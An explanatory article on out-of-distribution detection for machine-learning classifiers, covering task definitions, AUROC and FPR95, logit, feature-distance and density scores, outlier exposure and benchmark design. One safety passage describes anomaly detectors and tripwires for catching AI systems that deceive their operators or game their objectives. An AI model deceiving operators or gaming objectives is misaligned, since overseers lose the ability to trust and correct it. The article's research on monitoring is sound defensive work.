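# Testing whether machine-learning models recognise what they were not trained on

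## What it means to recognise something unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify inputs that are unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. The name dates from 2017, though statisticians have looked for outliers for far longer. Engineers want to detect these inputs because a trained model returns an answer to almost any input in the right format, even when its training data included nothing similar.

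A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. If the only classes are "cat" and "dog", a classifier shown a photograph of an aeroplane has to split its confidence between those two, and it may put nearly all of it on "dog". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a cat-and-dog classifier to make this point. The classifier learns features that separate cats from dogs, and an aeroplane can have the dog-like ones while resembling neither animal. Real classifiers fail in the same way. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise and returned a digit with 91% confidence.

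### Which differences count

In-distribution data, also called normal data, comes from the same source as the training data. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a new photograph from the same collection of pet pictures is in-distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes from a different source, as the aeroplane does. The boundary between the two is unclear, because every new photograph differs from the training photographs in some respect. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) say in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that only the training examples are unambiguously in-distribution. Whoever builds a test therefore has to define which differences count. An anomaly is then an input or event that the detector should flag under that definition.

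Most tests distinguish two kinds of difference from the training data. A semantic shift changes what the input shows, as when a model trained on pets is given a picture of an aeroplane. A covariate shift changes how the input looks but not its correct label, as when a cat appears in a cartoon instead of a photograph. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes both shifts using the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. Covariate shift alters only P(X), while semantic shift alters both P(Y) and P(X), because a new class also brings new kinds of picture.

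*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines semantic shift differently, as a change in the probability of a label given the input while the distribution of inputs, P(X), stays fixed. Read literally, this describes familiar pictures getting new labels. The survey's definition fits the aeroplane example better, because the aeroplane is a new kind of picture.

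Researchers also grade semantic shifts by distance. Near OOD inputs resemble the training data much more closely than far OOD inputs do. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier of apes and bears, for which a meerkat is near and a house number is far. They object to the word "near" because a known animal in an unfamiliar setting is even closer to the training data, and tests of OOD detection usually leave out such covariate shifts.

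The reason for the omission is that in most applications people want a classifier to handle the cartoon cat, so an alarm would be a nuisance. Yang and colleagues name exceptions, including medical imaging, where a cautious hospital might want the model to reject any scan that differs from its training data. The same input can therefore correctly count as an anomaly in one test and as normal in another.

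### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Anomaly detection starts from a definition of normal and flags departures from it. It treats all normal data as a single class. For example, an inspection system for a production line has to notice a scratched part, but it doesn't have to sort the good parts into classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) reserves the term for settings where the training data may contain some unnoticed anomalies.

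In open-set recognition, a model must label inputs from the classes it was trained on and reject inputs from any other class. A typical test is to train a model on six of the ten handwritten digits and hold back the other four as the unfamiliar classes.

OOD detection, in its usual form, is nearly the same task. It differs mostly in how people build the test. They treat one dataset as normal and a whole other dataset as the anomalies. For instance, small photographs of animals and vehicles might be normal, and pictures of house numbers the anomalies. Yang and colleagues regard the two tasks as one problem with two sets of conventions. Wang and colleagues ran methods from each field on the other's tests and found that a method good at one was likely to be good at the other.

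Failure prediction concerns the model's output. Its question is whether the answer the model just gave is wrong, wherever the input came from.

A single image can show how the four tasks differ. Guérin and colleagues brightened a standard set of test photographs in steps, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 37.9% at the strongest setting. But it labelled one photograph of a cat correctly at every setting. The text below explains what each task requires for that photograph.

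| Task | Question | Correct response to the over-bright cat |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Does the input depart from what the operators defined as normal? | Flag it, if normal means a properly exposed photograph |
| Open-set recognition | Does it belong to a known class, and to which? | Return "cat" |
| OOD detection | Does it come from a different source, in a respect that the test counts? | Flag it only if the test counts brightness |
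| Failure prediction | Is the model's answer wrong? | Accept it, because "cat" is right |

The reverse is true of an ordinary, unaltered photograph that the classifier gets wrong, which failure prediction should flag but an OOD detector should accept.

Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice by using the true labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD input and accepts every normal one. When the anomalies were new classes, the detector stopped a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors across 18 experiments. All the errors it missed were on normal inputs. It did worse on covariate shifts and on images altered deliberately to fool the classifier, where it also rejected many inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly.

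Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating detectors on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and instead score them on the classifier errors they catch. Jaeger and colleagues reach a similar view by a different argument. They point out that the usual OOD test rewards a detector for accepting a normal input even when the classifier has mislabelled it. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, report that most work still treats OOD detection and the detection of misclassifications as separate tasks. They propose using two scores, each with its own threshold, and accepting an answer only if the input passes as in-distribution and the predicted label passes as trustworthy. To show why a single number misleads, they compare two networks trained on the same photographs. The network that was better at spotting unfamiliar images was worse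 at ranking its own mistakes.

For a classifier with a definite right answer, the critics have the stronger argument, because a wrong label can harm a user whether or not the input was unfamiliar. But some of the uses that safety researchers have in mind involve no label. A security team looking for a new method of attack, or a hospital looking for a new pathogen, wants to know when an input is new. Detecting wrong labels and detecting novelty therefore need separate tests, and a report of a score should name the task.

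### Unknown to whom?

Anomalies also differ in whether the developers anticipated them when they built and tuned the detector. A kind of anomaly that they anticipated is called a known unknown, even if they have few or no examples of it, and a kind that they did not anticipate is called an unknown unknown.

The former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous, and machine-learning researchers use it in several incompatible ways. The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) defines an unknown unknown by the training data, as a class for which the model had no examples or description in training. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, by Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), defines it by the model's output, as an error made with high confidence. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also defines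 it by the model's output, and reserves "known unknowns" for unfamiliar inputs that leave the model unsure.

With no aeroplanes or descriptions of them in the training data, the aeroplane is an unknown unknown in the first sense. It is one in the second sense only if the classifier confidently calls it a dog. If the developers expected users to upload all sorts of unrelated images, including aeroplanes, it is a known unknown in the sense defined above.

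So "unknown" has to mean unknown to a particular agent. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) calls novelty an agent-specific concept, because an object can be new to one agent and familiar to another. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) adds that novelty depends on time, since what is unknown today may be common knowledge next month. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), compare the model's awareness with the world's in a single matrix.

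*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest treatment. It distinguishes novelty in the world, in what an agent can observe, and in the agent's internal state. It defines something as novel if it differs from past experience by more than a set threshold, and the measure of difference depends on the task. In its worked example, a cart must keep a pole balanced. A well-designed controller performed as well as before under reasonable changes to gravity, although its calculations still assumed the old value. The people who set the test must decide whether a detector should raise an alarm in such a case.

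Boult and colleagues also point out that anyone who generates novelties from a list, or from a fixed set of rules for altering the world, has produced a closed world, however large. The organiser of any test of this kind is in that position, because marking a detector right or wrong requires knowing which inputs are the anomalies. The most a test can do is use anomalies that are absent from the detector's training data and unknown to its developers. Collecting live data and labelling it afterwards means that nobody has to foresee an anomaly when the detector goes into service, but somebody must still recognise it before it can count towards a score.

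In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how aware people were of the risks and how well they understood them. They placed 170 under known knowns and 33 under known unknowns. Only two tested for unknown unknowns, and both were exploratory. One used language models to write new test questions, and the other had several models interact and observed the resulting behaviour.

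### A score and a threshold

In nearly all of this work, a detector has two parts, a scoring rule and a threshold. The rule gives each input a number, called the anomaly score, which might come from the model's confidence or from the distance between the input and the training data. The detector raises an alarm when the score is above the threshold. Papers often reverse the scale so that a high score means normal, and it helps to check the direction before comparing two papers.

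Suppose a detector attached to the cat-and-dog classifier gives these scores to five photographs.

| Photograph | Status | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | Normal | 0.1 |
| Dog in a park | Normal | 0.2 |
| Aeroplane | Anomaly | 0.4 |
| Cat half hidden by a curtain | Normal | 0.6 |
| Fox | Anomaly | 0.9 |

With the threshold at 0.5 the detector flags the fox, misses the aeroplane and raises a false alarm over the hidden cat. Other thresholds give other results, which makes it awkward to say how good the detector is. The usual summary avoids choosing one. AUROC is the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal input:

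AUROC = P(score of anomaly > score of normal input), with ties counting half.

Two anomalies and three normal inputs make six pairs. The fox scores higher than all three normal photographs, and the aeroplane scores higher than all but the hidden cat. The anomaly therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, giving an AUROC of about 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. This area equals the probability described above. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested a common distance-based detector on dogs. It scored 0.537, only slightly better than guessing.

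FPR95 does fix a threshold. It is the share of anomalies that the detector accepts as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so a lower FPR95 is better. With only three normal photographs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold must be just above 0.6. The detector then flags the fox but accepts the aeroplane, which is one of the two anomalies, so the FPR95 is 50%. FPR stands for false positive rate, which confuses newcomers because "positive" here means normal, so a false positive is an anomaly that the detector accepted.

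The same five scores thus give a good result on one measure (0.83) and a poor one on the other (50%). Neither figure gives the number of false alarms an operator would face in a working day, which depends on how rare anomalies are and where the operator sets the threshold.

### Why safety researchers want it

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues make the case for anomaly detection as a safety measure in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They point to organisations that run dangerous systems with few catastrophes, such as nuclear power plants and air traffic control, and expect powerful machine-learning systems to need similar care. Anomaly detectors can warn the operators of these systems about hazards. To be useful, they must catch most hazards and seldom raise false alarms, because people who hear constant false alarms start to ignore them.

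Their other argument concerns misuse. Someone who wants to use an AI system to cause harm has a reason to try a new method, because defenders already watch for the old ones. If a detector flagged something unfamiliar, it could switch the system to a safe fallback and alert a human. In their view, this is difficult because models have trouble learning internal representations that work for anomalies they have never seen. They wrote in 2021 that detectors for large-scale images could not reliably flag even random noise of a kind absent from their training.

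A 2022 post that Hendrycks co-wrote for the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series on the Effective Altruism Forum applies the argument to catastrophic risk. It describes using a detector to watch for AI systems that deceive their operators, game their objectives or already cause small-scale harm. An agent could also refuse any action that a detector marks as unprecedented.

The post raises objections to its own proposal. The bluntest is that detection comes too late, because an alarm about a rogue system is worthless if nobody can stop the system any longer. In response, the post proposes detectors that give substantial advance warning, and tripwires around systems that nobody yet considers safe. This works only for hazards that show smaller signs before the disaster. A related objection is that detection doesn't make a dangerous model any safer. The post mostly accepts this and treats detection as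 one layer of defence among several.

Another objection is that the problem will solve itself because more intelligent models will find anomalies easy to detect. The post replies that it would be hard to show that even a superintelligence could spot every malicious user with a new tactic and every rare catastrophe as it begins, with no room to improve the warning time. This sets a very high bar, and a sceptic could accept the reply while still expecting capable models to catch nearly everything that matters. People can check the post's second reply, which is that better general accuracy helps somewhat, but extending the trend to 100% accuracy would not come close to solving anomaly detection.

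Later measurements support this, at least for image networks. Li, Lu and colleagues compared models of many sizes on photographs of new classes that closely resemble the known ones. To find the best result any detector could achieve from a model's internal features, they trained a simple linear classifier on labelled normal inputs and anomalies. Results improved very slowly with model size, and even with the largest model, which was trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect 1. Actual detectors, which have no labelled anomalies to learn from, scored lower still.

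## How detectors compute an anomaly score, and what it measures

A classifier processes an image in layers. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called features, often hundreds or thousands of them, which describe the image. The last layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, and a larger logit means more evidence for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

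p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

A detector can compute its anomaly score from the probabilities, the logits or the features. Most detectors are post-hoc, meaning they leave the trained network unchanged. Post-hoc detectors take little compute to add to a large model, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) warns that they cannot make up for errors in the classifier's training.

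### Scores from probabilities and logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. The detector takes the largest class probability and treats a low value as a sign of an anomaly:

anomaly score = 1 − max p_k.

The maximum logit detector skips the softmax step and uses −max z_k as the anomaly score. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, found that this small change beat earlier detectors in all their large-scale tests. For one of those tests, they collected over 700,000 images of more than a thousand species as anomalies.

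The energy score, which dates from 2020, uses every logit:

energy = −log [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

The quantity after the minus sign, called the log-sum-exp, is always a little larger than the largest logit. Energy therefore behaves much like the negative of the largest logit, and a high energy indicates an anomaly.

Softmax discards information that the other two scores keep. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the maximum logit and the log-sum-exp by 5. The maximum softmax probability thus depends only on how far the largest logit is above the others. The scores can therefore disagree, as they do for these two inputs to a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks.

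| Input | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 0 | 0.73 | 10 | 10.3 |
| B | 3, 0, 0 | 0.91 | 3 | 3.1 |

Input A looks more anomalous by softmax, because its probability is split between cat and dog. Input B looks more anomalous by energy and by maximum logit, because there is little evidence for any class. The logits alone don't show which order is right. Energy is right if A is a photograph of a cat sitting next to a dog and B is a fox, but softmax is right if A is a fox with strong features of both animals and B is a blurred photograph of a cat.

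### Scores from distances between features

Other detectors work with the features, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs land far from the training data. The Mahalanobis detector of 2018 starts by running the training images through the network and averaging the features of each class c to get a class mean μ_c. It then measures how the features vary around their class means and pools this over all classes into one covariance matrix Σ. A new input with features f gets the score

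anomaly score = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c),

which is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, after adjusting for how much each feature normally varies.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 9 and 1, and the nearest class mean is at (0, 0). The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both a Euclidean distance of 3 from that mean. But the first scores 9/9 = 1 and the second scores 9/1 = 9, because a deviation of 3 is common for the first feature and rare for the second.

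The formula assumes that each class forms an oval cloud of roughly the same shape. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) note that the features of deep networks may not fit this assumption, and that the detector can then miss even artificial inputs designed as easy checks. Two later versions try to address this. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the input's distance to the mean of the whole training set, and Mahalanobis++ first rescales every feature vector to the same length.

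Nearest-neighbour detectors make no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. They store the features of the training images and score a new input by its distance to the k-th closest of them, where the developer chooses k. The detector must keep and search this large collection, which someone has to maintain as the normal data change. Yahiaoui and colleagues propose a compromise that groups the training images into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of each feature in each cluster. The simplest version of their score counts how many of a new input's features fall outside those limits.

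### How the detectors compare

Researchers usually compare detectors with OpenOOD, a shared collection of networks, normal datasets and anomalies. The table gives results compiled by Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) for *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet-1K has larger photographs in a thousand classes. The averages also include CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet.

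| Detector | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, ImageNet-1K | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.898 | 0.816 | 0.844 | 48.7% |
| Maximum logit | 0.899 | 0.843 | 0.856 | 49.7% |
| Energy | 0.900 | 0.840 | 0.854 | 50.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.879 | 0.667 | 0.725 | 63.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.914 | 0.826 | 0.855 | 43.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.922 | 0.826 | 0.862 | 43.2% |
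| ASH | 0.774 | 0.887 | 0.838 | 55.6% |
| FOLD-R | 0.923 | 0.880 | 0.879 | 40.1% |

FOLD-R, Park and colleagues' own detector, measures how sharply the energy score curves around an input's features, after clipping unusually large values inside the network. It has the best averages, but its AUROC is less than 0.04 above the 2016 baseline's, and it accepts 40% of anomalies at the usual threshold.

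Even that gain depends partly on a setting whose best value varies between datasets. Developers often use sample anomalies to choose such settings. When Park and colleagues chose the setting automatically from normal data alone, the average AUROC fell to about 0.862, level with nearest-neighbour distance.

The ranking also changes with the network. ASH, which prunes and rescales a network's internal activations before computing the energy, has the best ImageNet-1K result in the table, measured on a ResNet-50, a widely used image model from 2015. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) averaged results over a ResNet-50 and two transformer networks, and ASH scored only 0.621. Pasarkar and Dieng's own detector measures how much a new input would add to the diversity of the training features. It came first on ImageNet-1K with an average FPR95 of 39.0%,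 against 45.1% for the runner-up, a relative version of Mahalanobis++.

Their averages cover results that vary widely between kinds of anomaly. The new detector missed 12.9% of the anomalies in iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but 76.1% of those in SSB-Hard, a set of near OOD classes, even though that was the lowest miss rate of the 12 detectors on that set. Nearest-neighbour distance had the best AUROC of all on pictures of textures (0.937) but was not far from guessing on SSB-Hard (0.575).

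A detector can perform differently on networks with the same architecture if they were trained differently. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Many detectors did worse when the training departed from the standard recipe, and a network's accuracy did not reliably predict how well detectors would work on it. A published result therefore applies to a particular pairing of detector and network, and anyone who changes the network needs to run the test again.

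### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas won't solve the problem, because a detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution and these scores measure something else. Scores from logits measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose. Scores from features measure how far the input's features are from those of the training data. Either kind of score can misidentify where an input came from.

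Their test on dogs, where Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537, shows how distance can fail. The network classified the three classes it was trained on (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) with 95% accuracy, but Li and colleagues' plot of its features showed that dogs overlapped almost entirely with cats. A network can learn to distinguish cats from trucks without learning anything that distinguishes cats from dogs, and no distance formula can separate the two once their features overlap.

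Larger networks have a milder form of the problem. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an "oracle", on labelled anomalies. Even with the largest network, it scored an AUROC below 0.95, where 1 is perfect, in separating ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of similar but new classes.

The oracle can only draw a flat boundary, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this error irreducible for any detector that uses the features. Mahalanobis distance draws a curved boundary and could in principle catch anomalies that surround the normal data on all sides. The result is better read as an estimate of how much information about the anomalies is easy to extract from the last layer of features.

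Li and colleagues also found a problem with features that is harder to fix. Much of the gap between the detectors and the oracle came from features irrelevant to the anomalies in question. When they kept only the most useful directions in the feature space, Mahalanobis AUROC rose by over 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the anomalies to find those directions. The best choice for one set of anomalies also made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which anomalies to expect cannot know which features to keep.

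Logits have different problems. Many ImageNet photographs, like input A above, show objects from more than one class. These photographs are normal, but the classifier has low confidence in any single class. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, scores from logits had an AUROC of about 0.6. The opposite failure occurs when an anomaly strongly resembles one class. A small network that had been trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it had for real trucks. Pictures of stripes had the same effect on much larger networks, and the detectors did no better than chance on these pictures.

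These are chosen cases, and the averages are less extreme. Across 14 networks and three sets of anomalies, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, with a range of 45% to 83%. The averages for the maximum logit, energy and another logit-based score were also above 60%. Results were worse for text. On a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, all four scores accepted at least 95% of the anomalies from a dataset of image captions, which is no better than guessing at random.

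Some researchers try to separate doubt about the label from doubt caused by too little data. They may train several networks and measure how much the predictions differ, since the predictions should be similar where training data were plentiful. Li and colleagues object that these differences shrink as normal data accumulate, whereas anomalies remain just as possible. In their demonstration, detection did get worse with more training data. However, they fitted only the last layer of a network, and in that case predictions soon become similar as data are added. Networks trained in full can still differ in their predictions for inputs unlike any in training, so the demonstration doesn't rule out the approach.

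The scores are still informative, as an AUROC of 0.92 on CIFAR-10 shows. But their success depends on whether the features useful for the known classes also happen to distinguish the anomalies.

### Density models and the missing half of the ratio

An alternative is to model the normal data directly, which requires no class labels. A density model learns a function p(x) that is high where normal inputs are common and low where they are rare, and the anomaly score is −log p(x). Developers have used several kinds of generative model for this, including the diffusion models behind many image generators.

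In practice, these models can assign higher density to anomalies than to normal inputs. One reason is that in many dimensions the densest point can be unlike any ordinary sample. For example, if 10,000 independent numbers are drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the densest outcome is all zeros. But a list drawn this way, treated as a point in 10,000-dimensional space, is nearly always at a distance close to √10,000 = 100 from the all-zeros point. Statisticians call the region where nearly all samples fall the typical set.

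Some detectors therefore test whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses a ratio of the squared slope of the log-density to its curvature. For the Gaussian above, this ratio is the input's squared length divided by 10,000, which is about 1 for an ordinary sample and 0 for the list of zeros.

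Li and colleagues reply that "typical" depends on what the developer measures. If the test measures the average of the numbers instead of their Euclidean length, the list of zeros looks typical, because ordinary samples also average about 0. A list of 10,000 ones then looks strange, although its Euclidean length of 100 is typical.

They also have a more basic objection, which would apply even to a perfect density model. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is an anomaly are proportional to

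p(x | OOD) / p(x),

where p(x) is the density of normal inputs and p(x | OOD) is the density of anomalies. A density model supplies only the bottom of this fraction.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single number x. Normal inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and anomalies one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The ratio of the anomaly density to the normal density is exp(2x − 2), so larger values of x are always more suspicious.

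| x | Density of normal inputs, p(x) | Ratio p(x \| OOD) / p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 7.4 |

The values −2 and 2 have the same density, so a density model gives them the same anomaly score, but the ratio is about 3,000 times larger at 2. Scoring inputs by the true density gives an AUROC of 0.86, while scoring them by the ratio gives 0.92. A wrong density model can do better than the true one. If it places the centre of the normal data far to the left, inputs further right get higher anomaly scores, which is the correct order. Li and colleagues point out that the best centre for detection is minus infinity, even though this makes the model as wrong as possible about the normal data.

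The example works because the anomalies are known to lie on the right. If they had a mean of −2, the shifted model would score 0.08, much worse than guessing, while the true density would still score 0.86. So the true density is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know where the anomalies are.

Li and colleagues found the same tension in real models. They fitted a density model to ImageNet features, then deliberately worsened its fit to normal data by gradually replacing its covariance with one that treats all features alike. As they did so, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A modern diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting plants and animals from iNaturalist but failed badly on pictures of textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately despite never having trained on them.

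Density also depends on details the developer doesn't care about. Suppose half the normal photographs show dogs, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds, and half show cats, spread evenly over ten. A model that captures the frequency of each breed gives each dog breed a hundredth of the density of each cat breed, so every dog looks suspicious. A detector meant to notice other species should use a model that distinguishes dogs from cats but ignores breed.

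Several detectors approximate the ratio by dividing by a second density model that stands in for the anomalies. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods That ML Researchers Believe About OOD Detection*, defend this as a principled method, though others had seen it as a patch for faulty density models. Someone must therefore guess what the anomalies are like, and the detector's quality depends on that guess.

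### Training with sample anomalies

Outlier exposure supplies such a guess during training. The developer collects a set of outliers, meaning inputs that belong to none of the known classes, and trains the classifier to be unsure about them. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = average over normal (x, y) of CE(f(x), y) + α · average over outliers x′ of CE(f(x′), u).

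Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label, and CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the target. The target u gives every class the same probability, 1/K, and α sets how much weight the outliers get. If the classes are cat and dog and the outlier is a picture of an aeroplane, the second penalty is 0.69 when the classifier gives each class 50%, and 2.31 when it gives dog 99%. After training, the developer can use the maximum softmax probability as before, and it should now be low for inputs that resemble the outliers.

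Li and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with α = 0.5 and a separate collection of photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most of the semantic shifts they tried. The exception was handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs.

Along with this improvement, the classifier became less accurate on normal images, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% under covariate shift, which included noise, fog, blur and photographs of the same classes from other collections. Training a model to give low confidence on a wide range of images also makes it less able to label familiar objects that look unusual. This training suits a system that can hand doubtful cases to a person, but it is a poor choice for a car that has to recognise pedestrians in fog.

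A related method adds an extra class for "anything else" and trains it on sample anomalies. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the sample anomalies. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the extra class. The researchers conclude that the method works only when the sample anomalies are very similar to the ones that turn up later.

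This is less of a problem when the developer knows roughly what to expect. A hospital that wants to detect photographs of the wrong body part, for example, can collect plenty of them. Outlier exposure deals with known unknowns, and any benefit for unknown unknowns depends on how closely they resemble the outliers used in training.

### What large-scale pretraining changes

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that modern networks learn more than what separates a few classes. Developers first train them on a huge, varied collection of data (pretraining), so their features describe many things that the final task doesn't need. A network that learned to tell dogs from cats during pretraining can notice a dog even if its final task has only cats and trucks.

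Barkley and colleagues present the strongest evidence for this. They tested 59 combinations of pretrained networks and tasks, covering images and text, and fitted detectors to the networks' features without class labels or further training. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, their typicality detector reached an AUROC of 0.943 on the DINOv3 network. The best of Pasarkar and Dieng's 12 detectors scored 0.794 on the same pair of datasets, using smaller networks without such pretraining. The choice of detector also mattered less as the networks improved. A simple Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean did nearly as well as Barkley and colleagues' more elaborate method.

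Li and colleagues accept that pretraining generally helps, but add that the anomalies may not be new to the network. Several of the best networks in their tests had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its photographs. Detection improved sharply for these networks, although their accuracy hardly changed. A network can therefore have seen many examples of an anomaly that is missing from the labelled classes, and a good result is then little evidence of how well it would detect inputs it has never seen.

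Even with pretrained networks, detectors miss many near OOD inputs. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) assembled 655 photographs that had been in ImageNet's own validation set under wrong labels, such as a small striped fish labelled as an electric ray. None shows any of ImageNet's thousand classes. On a strong pretrained network, the best of 21 detectors for each test had an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO, an earlier hand-checked collection, and 65.0% on the new photographs. A pretrained DINOv3 network with 6.7 billion parameters did little better on the new photographs, at 64.4%.

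In the same study, Rozumnyi and colleagues showed that much of the difficulty lies in knowing which anomalies to look for. They used models that compare a photograph with written names, and gave them one list of known classes and one of possible anomalies. The detector flags a photograph if too little of its total similarity falls on the known names. The best FPR95 was about 51% when a language model wrote the list of anomalies, and 6.0% when the list included the anomalies' true names. The features were good enough, but with the language model's list the detector lacked the right alternatives to compare them with, much as a density model lacks the top of the ratio.

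Balachandran (2026) responds directly to Li and colleagues in *Decodable but Not Detectable* and mostly agrees with them. Across 19 settings with images, text and documents, a linear classifier trained on labelled anomalies had an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector without such labels matched it, but the size of the gap varied a lot. For office memos, the classifier scored 0.985 and Mahalanobis distance 0.937, while for messages about Mac hardware, the classifier scored 0.882 and the detectors between 0.51 and 0.60.

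Balachandran adds that some apparent failures come from a faulty test. One detector had scored 0.326 on the memos, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, because memos were among the classes in its training data and it had correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them from training, the same detector scored 0.911. A score well below 0.5 is therefore a reason to check the test before concluding that the detector failed.

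Detectors can perform worse outside images and text. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on models that predict the properties of materials, in 264 settings. Every detector that worked without labelled anomalies had a median AUROC within 0.01 of 0.5, the score for guessing. Classifiers trained on labelled anomalies did little better here, averaging 0.54. In most of these settings, the models' features seem to hold almost no usable information about which materials are unfamiliar, so a better scoring formula would do little to improve detection.

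## Choosing and building the anomalies

A detector's score depends heavily on which anomalies the test contains. Nearest-neighbour distance, for instance, did very well on pictures of textures but little better than guessing on SSB-Hard. Building a test therefore means choosing which changes count as anomalies, finding examples of them, and checking that the examples match that choice.

### Deciding what should raise an alarm

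The builder needs a list of changes that should raise an alarm and a second list, which is easy to forget, of changes that the model should handle without one. DCASE, which organises sound-recognition contests, ran one in 2025 on abnormal sounds from machines such as coffee grinders. The detectors were supposed to work whatever the background noise, so changes in that noise belonged on the second list. If an organiser recorded all the healthy machines in one factory and all the faulty ones in another, a detector could score well by recognising the factory.

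Whoever builds the lists also has to decide how broad each category is. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. It may have learned only to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat could count either as a new class or as an unusual animal. The builder can't decide this from the pictures alone and has to consider how people will use the classifier. If calling a cat a dog would cause trouble, the cat belongs on the alarm list.

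### Where the anomalies can come from

The quickest source of anomalies is another dataset. Using one takes almost no work, provides thousands of images, and lets other researchers repeat the test exactly. But Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that the choice of dataset is fairly arbitrary and that success on one may not carry over to real use. Some popular pairs are also too easy. By 2022, a detector had reached an AUROC above 0.995 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies.

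Two datasets also tend to differ in resolution, framing and processing, so a detector can separate them without using what the pictures show. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) left two image sets used in earlier papers out of *OpenOOD v1.5*, the current version of the shared benchmark described earlier, because obvious artefacts made the anomalies trivial to detect. They also compared the set-ups of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets, so many published scores are not comparable.

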